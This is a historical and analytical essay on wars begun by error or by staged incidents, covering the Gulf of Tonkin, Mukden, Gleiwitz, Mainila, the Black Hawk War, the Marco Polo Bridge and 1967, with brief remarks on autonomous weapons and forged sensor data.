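Phu Bai translated the Vietnamese phrase *hanh quan* as "military operations", but it can also mean a long march or, at sea, a voyage. The Navy's listening post at San Miguel in the Philippines intercepted the same message and took it for an instruction about refuelling. Because refuelling is not urgent, San Miguel gave its report a lower priority than Phu Bai's mistaken but more alarming version had received. San Miguel's report therefore came out at 2.38 p.m., two hours after the shooting had stopped and more than seven hours after Phu Bai's version had arrived.

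Phu Bai corrected itself much sooner. At 10.40 a.m., almost exactly when the destroyers opened fire, it reported that the only torpedo boat in its warning, damaged on 2 August, needed a tow and would apparently not take part in any operation. The other two boats were patrol craft without torpedoes and were helping with the salvage, which left no known attacker. NSA did not withdraw the warning, and in a report that evening it suggested that boats from another base, Quang Khe, had been involved. Those boats carried no torpedoes either. Their top speed was 44 knots, and by Hanyok's distances and times they would have needed more than 70 to reach the scene.

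At 3.33 p.m. the NSA issued a translation in which a North Vietnamese naval authority claimed to have shot down two planes and "sacrificed two ships". No American aircraft had gone down that night, but one could explain away the discrepancy by supposing that the North Vietnamese had mistaken flares for falling planes.

The translation combined two messages that San Miguel had intercepted four minutes apart. The first probably described 2 August, when the boats had fired at American planes and lost men. The second described the Americans' own flares and gunfire on 4 August, as seen from on or near the coast. San Miguel had reported the loss of "two comrades", not two ships, and the Vietnamese words, *dong chi* and *tau*, are hard to confuse.

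The timing was wrong too. A North Vietnamese radio operator had logged the first message for transmission barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire. Allowing for drafting, encoding by hand and relay through Haiphong, somebody must have composed it at about the time the supposed battle began, or earlier. NSA's translation omitted both the logging time and the time of interception, so officials who received it about three hours after the firing ended took it for a report on what had just happened.

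The analysts were not sure which battle the message described. Probably fewer than ten people were covering the crisis, in shifts of 12 to 16 hours, and some of the linguists were barely a year or two out of language school. They settled on 4 August because the interception had coincided with the fighting. Hanyok calls this choice a "coin toss", but the translation gave no indication that the analysts had been unsure.

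The evidence against an attack was mostly the absence of signals that an attack would have produced. On 2 August, when North Vietnamese boats did attack, the Americans had picked up tracking reports, orders and conversations between boats. On the night of 4 August they intercepted no attack orders, no talk between attackers and no emissions from the boats' radar. Without radar, the boats could hardly have found two ships more than 100 miles out to sea in the dark, especially as Haiphong's last accurate position for the ships was almost five hours old. On 6 August, the day after the air strikes, NSA urgently asked the intercept team on the *Maddox* for any proof of an attack. The team replied within five hours that it had none.

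### The dispute over what NSA left out

Hanyok found 122 relevant signals intelligence reports, but NSA's official version had relied on only 15. Of the 122, 59 concerned the supposed attack of 4 August. A chronology that NSA compiled in October 1964 used six of those 59, all of which suggested North Vietnamese aggression. Hanyok estimates that the agency left nearly 90 per cent of the available material out of its summaries and its final report. It also presented some material out of context. One summary contained the sentence "Khoai had met the enemy", which seemed to confirm a battle. In the original, headquarters had told a boat what to do "when" it met the enemy, and had sent the instruction after the shooting was over.

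NSA did not ask its stations for every intercept until 7 August, so many of the reports behind the 90 per cent figure came out days after the air strikes. The figure is therefore better evidence of how the agency defended its story afterwards than of what it kept from Johnson on the day. Before the strikes, the damage came mainly from the uncorrected warning and the faulty translation.

The later omissions still had consequences when Senator William Fulbright, who had steered the resolution on the war through the Senate, reopened the matter in 1968. According to the Senate hearing record, he wanted to establish the truth, not to assign blame. His committee received the contents of the October chronology, and McNamara assured it that the signals intelligence was "unimpeachable".

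Hanyok wrote that nobody had manufactured evidence, and he saw no conspiracy. He thought the staff believed in the attack and explained away the contrary evidence. The U.S. Naval Institute incorrectly says he found that somebody had falsified intercepts.

Louis Giles, NSA's director of policy, replied to Hanyok in the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that there had been no attack but denied that the agency had skewed or withheld anything. He argued that the Marines' warning was prudent, since most commanders would rather have a false warning than none, and that the October chronology was an internal history with few readers. He also argued that the lack of an intercepted attack order could not prove there had been no attack, and that NSA was in no position to contradict eyewitnesses. Doubt over the word "comrades", he said, had reached Johnson himself. Giles also denied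 that the air strikes had depended on the intercepts, quoting McNamara's 1968 testimony that they were "not the deciding factor".

Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, correctly pointed out that these were Senator Stuart Symington's words and that McNamara had merely agreed with them. But McNamara had just told Symington that he would have reached the same conclusions without the intercepts, so Giles had the gist of the testimony right. Hanyok's point about the chronology is stronger. The chronology's compiler had proposed a joint post-mortem to the directors of NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency in a memorandum of August 1964, which is hard to reconcile with its being an internal history. Johnson had heard that there was some doubt, but his experts had also given him a false reason to set it aside. They had told him that "two comrades" might mean two boats,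 which it cannot mean in Vietnamese.

The two men also disagreed about missing papers. The Vietnamese text behind the 3.33 p.m. translation has disappeared, and so has a translation by San Miguel. Giles thought that routine destruction of raw material might explain the loss. Hanyok answered that the missing items were finished, numbered reports, and that such reports survive for other intercepts from that week. This makes the gap suspicious, but Hanyok concedes that he has no single document proving intent.

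### Washington's clock

Times from Hanyok, converted from Greenwich time, and from the U.S. Naval Institute and other records give this sequence for 4 August in Washington.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.15 a.m. | Phu Bai warns of a possible operation against the patrol |
| 9.12 a.m. | McNamara tells Johnson that the *Maddox* is on alert again |
| 9.55 a.m. | McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk discuss retaliation |
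| 10.40 a.m. | The destroyers open fire |
| 12.35 p.m. | The firing ends |
| 12.57 p.m. | The Pacific command recommends air strikes |
| 1.27 p.m. | Herrick's message of doubt arrives |
| 3.33 p.m. | NSA issues its translation |
| 4.08 p.m. | McNamara asks whether there was an attack at all |
| 5.23 p.m. | The Pacific commander tells the Pentagon that the translation has strengthened the case |
| 11.30 p.m. | Aircraft take off from the *Ticonderoga* |
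| 11.36 p.m. | Johnson announces the strikes on television |

Officials began planning their reply before the reported attack. When McNamara telephoned Johnson at 9.12, he had only an intelligence warning and a report of hostile ships, according to a chronology in the Lyndon B. Johnson Library. *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 4 August 1964*, by Coleman, Selverstone and Matthews, adds that the ships were appearing on the *Maddox*'s radar and then disappearing. The destroyers had still not fired a shot at 9.55, when, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation* (1964), Rusk mentioned going after the boats and McNamara said that he would rather "pick out a target of our own".

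Washington had no voice contact with the ships. Daniel Ellsberg read Herrick's cables in the Pentagon that day. In *Excerpt from Ellsberg's Memoir, Secrets*, he recalls that they came so fast he felt he was following the action in real time. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, also had only cables. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Summary of Key Messages Leading to JCS Decision to Order Reprisal Attacks*, his command called for air strikes half an hour before Herrick reported his doubts. Johnson approved a strike within three hours of the end of the firing.

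Herrick's doubts reached McNamara, who asked Sharp at 4.08 p.m. whether there might have been no attack. Sharp admitted a "slight possibility" and advised delaying the strike until they had a definite indication of what had happened. McNamara agreed to wait, but he left the order in force and kept the crews standing by. Sharp expected to know more by 6 p.m.

At 5.23 Sharp called the Pentagon again. He still had no report from the *Turner Joy*, but he now had NSA's translation mentioning the two sunken ships, which he thought "pins it down better than anything so far". San Miguel's version, which mentioned the two comrades, had been one of his reasons for doubt. McNamara was satisfied and released the strike. It was about half past four in the morning in the Gulf and still dark, so nobody had yet made the daybreak search for wreckage that Herrick wanted.

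These two calls are the best evidence against Giles's claim that the strikes were based mainly on eyewitness reports. Those reports had not been enough for McNamara at 4.08, and the important new evidence by 5.23 was an intercept.

McNamara and the Joint Chiefs listed five reasons for believing the attack had happened: a searchlight and gunfire reported by the *Turner Joy*, lights seen on a boat, the shots at American planes, the two lost ships, and Sharp's judgement. The evidence for the shots and the lost ships came from NSA's translation of signals intelligence, and Sharp's judgement relied heavily on it. An error in the translation would therefore undermine three of the five reasons.

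At each stage, somebody passed on a conclusion without the uncertainty behind it. Herrick received the Marines' inference as an enemy plan, and McNamara received the analysts' guess as an enemy admission. On 5 August, Johnson (1964), in *The Tonkin Gulf Incident*, told Congress of "further deliberate attacks" as fact. The strike would go ahead unless somebody cancelled it, so those who doubted the attack had until early evening to make their case. Nothing in the Gulf required this deadline, because no missiles were on their way, as they would be in the kind of crisis Schelling describes, and the carriers could have struck a day later with much the same effect.

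### The resolution, and what Johnson and McNamara knew

Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution on 7 August, with only two senators voting against it. The resolution authorised the president to "take all necessary measures" to repel attacks on American forces and prevent further aggression. Johnson compared it to a grandmother's nightshirt because it covered everything. William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, had prepared a resolution granting similar powers in June, before either incident, but Johnson had shelved it because he feared looking immoderate in an election year.

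McNamara misled Congress most plainly about the South Vietnamese raids. In a recorded call on the morning after the first clash, he told Johnson there was "no question" the raids had a bearing on it. On 6 August he told senators that the Navy "was not associated with, was not aware of" any South Vietnamese actions. The National Security Archive concludes from one of the recordings that his public statements followed Johnson's instructions. Senators also heard that the *Maddox* had been 30 miles from the coast on 2 August, but the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Aftermath of the Gulf of Tonkin Incident* puts the distance at 14 to 18 miles.

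What the two men knew about 4 August is less damning. By late afternoon McNamara knew that the commander on the scene doubted most of the contacts, and others were voicing doubts openly enough that Johnson wanted immediate verification. There is no sign that either man knew the NSA had combined two messages. The National Security Archive thinks senior officials were unaware of the gaps in the intelligence. A few days later Johnson said the "stupid sailors were just shooting at flying fish".

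### Error, willing belief or deception

Some evidence points to an honest mistake. Teams from the Navy and the Defense Department interviewed pilots and crews within weeks and concluded that the attack had been real. McNamara still found the evidence convincing in his memoirs. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2b*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, treats the attack as genuine and calls Hanoi's reasons for it "puzzling".

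The historian Edward Drea notes that many of Johnson's detractors have long claimed he escalated the war through fraud. In a book quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute, the army officer H. R. McMaster accuses Johnson and McNamara of using a questionable report to improve Johnson's chances of election and to answer his opponent Barry Goldwater, who called him soft. The charge of deception holds for what they said about the raids but is weaker for the attack itself. If McNamara, the defence secretary, had wanted only a pretext, he would have had little reason to ask his admiral whether the attack had happened and then wait more than an hour for the answer.

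The record best fits the view that officials "chose to believe" in the attack, a phrase from a National Security Archive summary that appears in History News Network's *Gulf of Tonkin 1964* (2006). They had discussed targets before the first shot and already had a draft resolution. Ray Cline, then a deputy director of the CIA, recalled that everyone knew Johnson disliked uncertainty, and that his staff had orders to give the facts without comment on the quality of the evidence. McNamara looked for confirmation but stopped once he found some.

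The air strikes of 5 August were accidental in the broad sense, because leaders ordered them on a false belief that came from equipment errors and misread messages. This does not make the whole Vietnam War accidental, since sustained bombing of the North began only in March 1965, after an attack on an American base at Pleiku in February.

A similar incident occurred on 18 September 1964. Two other destroyers on a Desoto patrol fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts in the Gulf and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The Joint Chiefs again began to prepare a strike, but this time they also ordered a search for the next morning. Herrick had asked for a search in August. This one took no more than a morning and found no debris or oil. Johnson did not retaliate, though the search may not have been the only reason, since he already had his resolution by then.

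## Mukden, Gleiwitz and Mainila: incidents staged to justify a war

Officials in the Gulf of Tonkin drew the wrong conclusion from confusing reports, whereas people who stage an incident choose the culprit first and then produce an event to fit. They leave physical evidence, such as a broken rail or a dead body, that seems to implicate the adversary. The evidence need not survive a careful investigation, because the army usually moves before one can begin.

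| | Mukden | Gleiwitz | Mainila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 18 September 1931 | 31 August 1939 | 26 November 1939 |
| Organisers | Japanese army officers | The German SS | The Soviet side |
| Accused | Chinese soldiers | Polish raiders | Finnish gunners |
| Trace | A damaged rail | A body at a radio station | Shellfire and reported casualties |
| Audience | Tokyo as well as foreign governments | The German public and the foreign press | The Soviet public and foreign governments |
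| Time until the army attacked | About 90 minutes | Less than nine hours | Four days |
| Had the government chosen war? | No | Yes | Yes |

### The explosion at Mukden

Japan owned the South Manchuria Railway in north-east China and stationed the Kwantung Army there to guard it. At about 10 p.m. on 18 September 1931, an explosion occurred on the line just north of Mukden, now Shenyang. A Japanese lieutenant on patrol with six men said they had found part of a rail missing and that someone had then shot at them from the fields. TIME's *CHINA* gives the Japanese claim that the blast tore up 31 inches of track. The southbound express nevertheless passed over the spot and reached Mukden on time.

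At 11.30 Japanese troops attacked a nearby barracks that housed some 10,000 Chinese soldiers, who had orders to avoid a clash. Other Japanese troops attacked the walled city. By 7.30 the next morning they had taken the arsenal and the airfield, and Japanese units had gone into action along 400 miles of railway. The Japanese said they buried 320 Chinese soldiers at the barracks, where they had lost two of their own.

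IMTFE's *Japanese Aggression Against China*, part of the judgment of the Allied tribunal in Tokyo on Japan's wartime leaders, gives the fullest account of the plot. The tribunal found that officers of the Kwantung Army and the General Staff had planned the incident, and several of them had admitted it. Eight days beforehand, they had secretly installed heavy guns in a Japanese compound at Mukden. The commander of a company at Fushun, an hour and a half away, had asked residents what they would do if his men had to go to Mukden because of an event on 18 September, and had asked railway officials to keep a train ready at night.

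Colonel Itagaki, the senior staff officer at Mukden that night, gave an innocent explanation for the guns. He said that about 10,000 Japanese troops in Manchuria faced some 200,000 Chinese, so the army had a plan to strike at Mukden if the Chinese attacked. A tribunal run by the victors was unlikely to favour him, but his explanation does not account for how the officer at Fushun had the right date. The defence had to argue that the officer guessed it.

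The speed of the attack is weaker evidence that the incident was staged, because a nervous garrison that had staged nothing might also have attacked within 90 minutes if it had an emergency plan. The speed of an automated response would be even weaker evidence, since automated defences can respond within seconds whether an attack is real or staged.

The League of Nations sent a commission under the British diplomat Lord Lytton, which reached China in April 1932. By then Japan had set up a puppet state in Manchuria. The commission's findings, as quoted by the online archive ibiblio, were that an explosion had undoubtedly occurred on or near the railway, but that the damage, if any, was "not in itself sufficient to justify military action". The commission also found that the Japanese operations that night were not legitimate self-defence, though it allowed that officers on the spot might have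 thought they were defending themselves. It did not say who had set the charge. The Japanese Government (1932) sent the League its own observations on the report that November. The Library of Congress's catalogue entry for the report, the League of Nations' *Situation in Manchuria* (1932), still attributes the explosion to "anti-Japanese activists".

### Gleiwitz and Mainila

On the evening of 31 August 1939, a small SS team posing as Poles seized a radio station at Gleiwitz, a German town near the Polish border, and broadcast a short message in Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a 43-year-old Silesian farmer and salesman whom the SS had killed to serve as evidence of a Polish attack. The raid was one of about two dozen fake attacks arranged by the SS leaders Heinrich Himmler and Reinhard Heydrich. Germany invaded Poland at dawn the next day.

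Much of what we know about the raid comes from its leader, Alfred Naujocks, who described it to the Allies after the war and had reason to present himself as merely following orders. Other evidence shows that Germany had already chosen war. On 22 August, Hitler told his generals that he would provide a propaganda reason for the war, and that it did not matter whether it was plausible. He first set the invasion for 26 August, then postponed it, and signed the new order on 31 August, hours before the raid. When he addressed the Reichstag on 1 September, he spoke of Polish border attacks but did not mention Gleiwitz.

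On 26 November 1939, shells fell on Mainila, a Soviet village near the Finnish border. The Soviet government said that Finnish artillery had killed four soldiers and wounded nine, and demanded that Finland move its troops back 20 to 25 kilometres. Finland replied that it had no guns within range and that the shots had come from the Soviet side, and it proposed a joint inquiry. The Soviet Union renounced the two countries' non-aggression pact on 28 November and attacked on 30 November, four days after the shelling.

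The Russian historian Pavel Aptekar later read the daily reports of Soviet units in the area and found no recorded losses at the time of the shelling. This is weaker evidence than a confession, but together with the range of the Finnish guns and the refusal of an inquiry, it makes the Soviet account very hard to believe.

Neither war was accidental, even in the broad sense, and better evidence would not have prevented either one. Hitler and Stalin could learn nothing from an investigation of attacks that their own sides had staged. McNamara, by contrast, might have called off the strike on North Vietnam if someone had shown him that the translation was wrong.

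### Officers who committed their government

Most of Japan's leaders were not part of the Mukden plot. The foreign minister, Shidehara, wanted to settle Japan's disputes with China by negotiation. When he heard that the army was massing troops and ammunition, he complained to the war minister, Minami, who sent General Tatekawa to stop whatever the officers were planning. According to the tribunal, Tatekawa was the plot's leader in Tokyo. He reached Mukden at 1 p.m. on the day of the explosion and let the local officers take him to an inn, where he listened to the gunfire in the company of geisha and then slept until morning.

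Japan's diplomats in Mukden had also picked up warnings, but they seem to have underestimated them. According to a report from Mukden relayed in *The Minister in China (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, the Japanese consulate assured the Americans at 5 p.m. that day that the chance of immediate trouble had practically passed. That night a consular official, Morishima, urged Itagaki to negotiate. A major drew his sword and threatened to kill anyone who interfered.

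Prime Minister Wakatsuki learned of the fighting from Minami between six and seven the next morning. At ten the cabinet met, heard Minami describe the operation as "an act of righteous self-defense", and resolved not to expand it. Japan's vice foreign minister said that day that the army had orders to stop all further aggressive operations, according to a dispatch in the U.S. Department of State's *List of Papers*. Minami showed Wakatsuki a line on a map that he said the troops would not cross, but they crossed it almost every day.

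On 21 September a brigade of 4,000 men marched into Manchuria from Korea, then a Japanese colony, without the emperor's approval, which the regulations required. The ministers could still say that the army had disobeyed them, but the next day the cabinet agreed to pay for the move. The emperor's approval followed later.

Japan's government had reasons to fear its own officers. In 1928 a Kwantung Army colonel arranged the murder of Chang Tso-lin, the Chinese ruler of Manchuria, by having his train blown up. The conspirators hoped the killing would bring the whole army into action, but a staff officer who apparently did not understand the plan got in the way. When the prime minister tried to court-martial those responsible, the army resisted, and his cabinet fell in 1929. By the time Wakatsuki took office in April 1931, a gunman had shot his predecessor, and officers had prepared and then abandoned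 a coup.

Mukden therefore comes much closer to an accidental war than the other two cases. Neither the Chinese government nor the Japanese cabinet had decided to fight, and the fighting began with an unauthorised act. But Minami was a member of that cabinet, and the tribunal concluded that he had shielded the army from the first morning, so it is unclear whose intentions should count as the government's. The war also looked less accidental the longer it continued. By the time of the clash at the Marco Polo Bridge in 1937, Japan had controlled Manchuria for years.

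Like Wakatsuki's cabinet, a cabinet whose autonomous weapon had fired without orders would face a fight it had not chosen and would have to decide whether to disown it. In one respect the decision would be easier than Wakatsuki's, because the officers behind the Mukden incident had allies in the war ministry. But the officers who bought the weapon and vouched for it might have allies there too, and they would have their own reasons to insist that it had fired at a real attacker.

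### A third party with false data

The officers at Mukden needed explosives and a patrol that would support their false account. Altering the data an automated system receives may be enough to deceive it. A third country that wanted Norland and Sudland to fight could insert false missile tracks into Norland's warning network, or make a Norland ship appear to be in Sudland's waters.

Cold War strategists such as Herman Kahn used the term "catalytic war" for a war between two states that a third party sets off. More recently, Horowitz and colleagues have warned that an adversary can feed a neural network false data, and Modern Diplomacy has listed hacking among the possible sources of a false nuclear warning. A third party could use either method.

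A case of this deception has been documented, though no war is known to have followed from it. In June 2021 the system that ships use to broadcast their positions showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. The U.S. Naval Institute's news service reported that webcams showed both ships still in harbour at Odesa. It is not publicly known who faked the tracks. Russia does not appear to have acted on them, and anyone with a second source could see they were false.

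Unlike the officers at Mukden, a third party does not command the army that is supposed to respond, so it has to make Norland's leaders believe the false warning strongly enough to act. If Norland's missiles are vulnerable to a first strike, a single forged source might be enough. If the missiles are safe in submarines, the third party would probably have to forge several independent sources at once and keep them consistent while people checked them.

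The danger is therefore greatest where nobody checks the evidence. In August 1964, errors alone were enough to lead the United States to launch air strikes, and a deceiver who knew what Washington expected to hear could have supplied more convincing evidence. If an autonomous weapon fired because of forged data, the third party would not need to persuade anyone, though the two governments might still stop the fighting if the forgery was discovered quickly.

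### Calling an attack a malfunction

A government can also tell the opposite lie, by attacking on purpose and claiming that a machine malfunctioned. This lie is useful because the victim then hesitates to retaliate, since retaliating for an accident would make it look like the aggressor.

Japan benefited from a similar hesitation in 1931. According to a U.S. Department of State summary, the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, told reporters on 19 September that the clash was apparently between subordinates and that the two governments were not so far involved, so the Kellogg Pact, the 1928 treaty renouncing war, did not apply. Four days later he opposed a League inquiry because, according to ibiblio, Japan's ambassador had convinced him that pressure would only weaken the civilians in the cabinet. The American minister in China had already telegraphed that he found no evidence of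 an accident or of the work of "minor and irresponsible officials". Stimson's caution had some basis, because the cabinet had lost control of the army, but the army used the time to take more of Manchuria.

The clearest documented lie about a malfunction was told to hide a spy flight rather than an attack. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 deep inside its territory. American officials assumed that the pilot was dead and said that a weather research plane was missing after its pilot had reported trouble with his oxygen. They suggested that it might have crossed the border on autopilot. The story failed within days, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he had the pilot alive.

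No government is publicly known to have passed off a deliberate attack as a fault in an autonomous weapon. A successful lie would be hard to detect, so the absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring. However, the excuse is plausible for a single missile, but not for forty or for a second "malfunction" in the same month. It also requires a government to tell its allies and arms customers that its weapons cannot be trusted.

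More seriously, false claims of malfunction make honest ones harder to believe. Suppose Sudland thinks it equally likely that a Norland missile was fired on purpose or by accident, and knows that Norland would always report a real accident. If Norland would lie after one deliberate attack in ten, its claim of a malfunction raises the probability of an accident from 50 to about 91 per cent. If Norland would lie every time, the claim leaves the probability at 50 per cent, and Norland must find another way to convince Sudland that a real malfunction occurred.

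## Whether an incident alone has ever started a war

For *The Causes of War*, the historian Geoffrey Blainey studied the origins of nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth, and he found it hard to name one that was accidental. In his view, leaders intend their wars but not the length, the bloodshed or the defeat. He thought the usual cause was optimism. Two countries can quarrel for generations without fighting, and they go to war when leaders believe that fighting will win them something they cannot get in peace.

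### The sceptics

Pottinger and Turpin (2024), in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, apply Blainey's argument to China and Taiwan. They note that an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and that a Chinese fighter pilot flew into an American spy plane in 2001. People died both times and relations suffered, but neither country came close to war. They conclude that a mishap can be a pretext for war but not a cause. They argue that if war followed a collision near Taiwan, it would be because Beijing had decided the time was right.

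The two accidents are good evidence that a mishap is not enough by itself to start a war, but they don't show that a mishap could never push an undecided government into one, which is the case most people who fear accidental war have in mind. The claim about Taiwan also can't be tested, because it treats any war that follows a mishap as proof of an earlier decision to fight. Ding takes the opposite view in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, and considers an accident at sea one of the likelier triggers of a conflict between the United States and China.

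Pottinger and Turpin also worry that the fear of accidental war itself does harm. If Chinese commanders know that Washington dreads a collision, they can fly closer to American aircraft in the hope that the Americans will stay away. This is plausible, though Pottinger and Turpin say only that Beijing may have reasoned this way.

The American historian Marc Trachtenberg reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *History Teaches*, he describes war as the outcome of a political process that can take years, so no single day's event explains it. He doubts that the fear of a surprise attack was ever a major problem in international politics. If he is right, the situation that worried Schelling, in which each side is tempted to strike because the other might, has hardly ever occurred. Trachtenberg says the historical support for this idea came from one reading of July 1914, in which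 mobilisation plans dragged Europe into war, and that the documents do not support this reading.

*New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) debates whether the First World War was an accident. Trachtenberg argues that it was not, for two reasons. First, the governments gave very little thought to what a settlement might look like, which is odd if they were struggling to keep the peace. Second, the danger of war is what makes people compromise in a crisis, so moving towards the brink was a way of bargaining and does not prove that the generals had taken over. Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker think he is too easy on Germany, which they believe wanted a war before Russia finished rearming, but their view also implies that the war was not an accident.

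According to Quackenbush, modern research supports the view that the First World War began with deliberate choices. But Robert Jervis, who introduces the debate with Trachtenberg, expects no consensus about 1914 to last. Austria wanted a war with Serbia, and some German leaders wanted one with Russia, but a state that chooses a small war can end up in a large one. Trachtenberg quotes his teacher, Raymond Sontag, as saying that Hitler had no thought of starting a world war when he began to put pressure on Poland in 1939.

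In *Between Peace and War* (1981), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow used the term "justification of hostility" for crises in which leaders have already decided on war. The leaders use a provocation to arouse the public, make demands they expect the other side to refuse, defend those demands by appealing to accepted principles, hide their real aims, and then treat the refusal as grounds for war. The Soviet Union's conduct after the shelling of Mainila fits this pattern closely, including its demand that Finland pull back its troops. McKinley's conduct after the loss of the *Maine* does not fit, because in April he still hoped Spain would accept his demands.

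In a 1995 article, the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found that three, or less than 5 per cent, were pre-emptive, meaning that they began mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked very soon. The three were the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Reiter suggested that leaders hold back because whoever strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose the support of other countries.

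Reiter's figure is evidence against the theory that mutual fear often causes war. It is less decisive about accidental war, which can also start without pre-emption. The American strikes of August 1964 were retaliation for a supposed attack, and a count of pre-emptive wars would miss a war that began that way. Two of Reiter's three cases, 1914 and 1967, are also Scheideler's two examples of inadvertent war.

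Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war and add that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation. The Gulf of Tonkin is a counterexample unless the definition of an accident excludes a misread radar and a botched translation. Horowitz and colleagues also mention that nuclear-armed states have spent vast sums on preventing unintended escalation. That spending may partly explain the apparent absence of accidental wars, in which case the absence is a poor reason to worry less.

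The dispute matters for theory because, as Quackenbush observes, scholars still build theories of deterrence and bargaining partly on the idea of accidental war. In the bargaining theory that Trachtenberg borrows from Schelling, two governments that both regard war as a disaster can frighten each other by going to the brink only if there is some chance that war will start unintentionally. If everybody knew that wars never start that way, going to the brink would not work as a threat.

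### A white flag in Illinois

Reiter's list covers wars between states, so it omits the wars the United States fought against Native nations. Andrew Szarejko looked for evidence in those wars in *Do Accidental Wars Happen?* (2021) and concluded that accidental wars do occur. The Black Hawk War of 1832 is a good test of that claim because the first fight began when militiamen shot at people who had come to talk.

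The quarrel behind the Black Hawk War dated from 1804, when a delegation from two allied peoples, the Sauks and the Meskwakis, went to St Louis to obtain a pardon for a Sauk held there for murder. The delegates signed a treaty that gave up fifteen million acres, including most of western Illinois. Jung (2020), in *'The Path to Glory is Rough'*, calls this theft. Their people had not authorised them to sell any land, they thought they had sold only some hunting grounds, and Jung has little doubt that the American negotiator, William Henry Harrison, lied to them about the extent. When settlers arrived in large numbers in the late 1820s, one Sauk leader, Keokuk, reluctantly accepted removal to the west, but another, Black Hawk, refused.

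In April 1832 Black Hawk led more than a thousand people, many of them women and children, back across the Mississippi into Illinois. He hoped for help from other Native nations and from the British, but by mid-May he knew none was coming. On 14 May about 275 militiamen under Major Isaiah Stillman camped a few miles from him. Black Hawk later said he had meant to give up and go back. He sent three men with a white flag to arrange a meeting, and five more to watch from a distance. The militiamen took the three into their camp, caught sight of the other five, suspected a trap and started shooting. Black Hawk attacked with about 40 warriors, and the militia fled, leaving twelve dead.

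After that the government wanted Black Hawk defeated. On 1 August he tried to surrender to an American steamboat on the Mississippi, again under a white flag, and the crew opened fire. Soldiers and militia killed hundreds of his people over that day and the next as they tried to cross the river.

There is a strong case for calling this an accidental war. Nobody had ordered the militia to fire on a flag of truce, the militiamen misread what they saw, and Black Hawk was looking for a way out. No cabinet had met to choose war before the shooting. But Jung regards the treaty of 1804 as the principal cause, and the government was determined to move Black Hawk's people off the land whether or not anybody fired on 14 May. Without the shooting, they might have left alive, but they would still have lost their homes under threat of the same force.

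### The missing private at the Marco Polo Bridge

A treaty of 1901 allowed Japan to keep troops near Beijing. On the night of 7 July 1937, one Japanese company was holding an exercise by the Marco Polo Bridge, about ten miles south-west of the city. The bridge was close to Wanping, a small walled town with a Chinese garrison. At about 10.40 p.m. the Japanese heard shots. Historians still do not know who fired them. The company commander called the roll and found that a private, Shimura Kikujiro, was missing.

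Shimura soon turned up unhurt. Accounts differ on whether he had got lost or stopped to relieve himself. By then his commander had reported him missing, and Japanese officers were demanding to search Wanping. The Chinese refused but agreed to a joint inquiry. Both sides brought up more men, somebody fired again before dawn, and the Japanese attacked at about 5 a.m.

The local commanders arranged a truce on 9 July and signed a settlement on 11 July that included a Chinese apology. But on the same day, the cabinet in Tokyo announced that it was sending reinforcements. The Japanese army was divided. Ishiwara Kanji, who had helped plan the plot at Mukden and now ran the general staff's operations division, warned that Japan would get stuck in China when it should be preparing for the Soviet Union. Other officers thought that one hard blow would make the Chinese leader, Chiang Kai-shek, accept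 terms. The war minister told the emperor that this would take about a month.

Chiang had been giving ground in the north for years to gain time. In December 1936 two of his own generals had kidnapped him to make him resist Japan, and he could not easily retreat again. He moved divisions north, and on 17 July he declared that China had reached the limit of what it could concede. The Japanese launched a general attack on 28 July and soon held Beijing. In August the fighting spread to Shanghai, and the war lasted eight years.

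Japanese officers planned the Mukden incident, but there is no good evidence that they planned the clash at the Marco Polo Bridge, and neither government had chosen to go to war that July, so the start looks accidental. But three weeks passed between the first shots and the general attack, and for more than two of them the governments had a signed settlement they could have upheld. Optimism about winning, which Blainey treats as a cause of war, explains Japan's conduct in those weeks better than the private's disappearance does.

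Japan and China would probably have fought anyway, since Japan kept pushing into northern China and Chiang was running out of concessions he could make. But if Ishiwara had prevailed, the war might have come years later, and Japan would have entered the 1940s without an army tied down in China.

### A false report from Moscow

In the spring of 1967 Israel and Syria were clashing along their border, and on 7 April Israeli pilots shot down six Syrian aircraft. Syria publicly criticised the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, for failing to protect it. Nasser first told the Syrians that Egypt's commitment did not cover such clashes. Then, on 13 May, Soviet officials told Egypt that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria. By some accounts they spoke of ten or more brigades.

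There were no such brigades. Nasser ordered his army into the Sinai peninsula, next to Israel, and sent his chief of staff, Muhammad Fawzi, to Damascus to check the report. Fawzi examined aerial photographs, found nothing unusual and told Cairo so. United Nations observers saw no build-up either. Israel's prime minister, Levi Eshkol, offered to take the Soviet ambassador to the border, but the ambassador declined. Within days the Egyptian leaders had good reason to think the report was wrong, but they kept moving troops into Sinai.

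A UN force had stood between Egypt and Israel since the war of 1956. Egypt asked for part of it to leave. The UN secretary-general, U Thant, replied that the force would either stay or leave as a whole, and Nasser told it to leave. Scheideler, who follows the political scientist Janice Stein, puts much of the blame on U Thant, who could have gained time by consulting other governments. He also mentions confusion in the Egyptian general staff, which put troops in positions that looked offensive. Israel called up its reserves and tried to reassure Egypt that its aims were limited.

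On 22 May Nasser announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea, to Israeli ships. Jordan signed a defence pact with him on 30 May. On 5 June Israel attacked and destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground.

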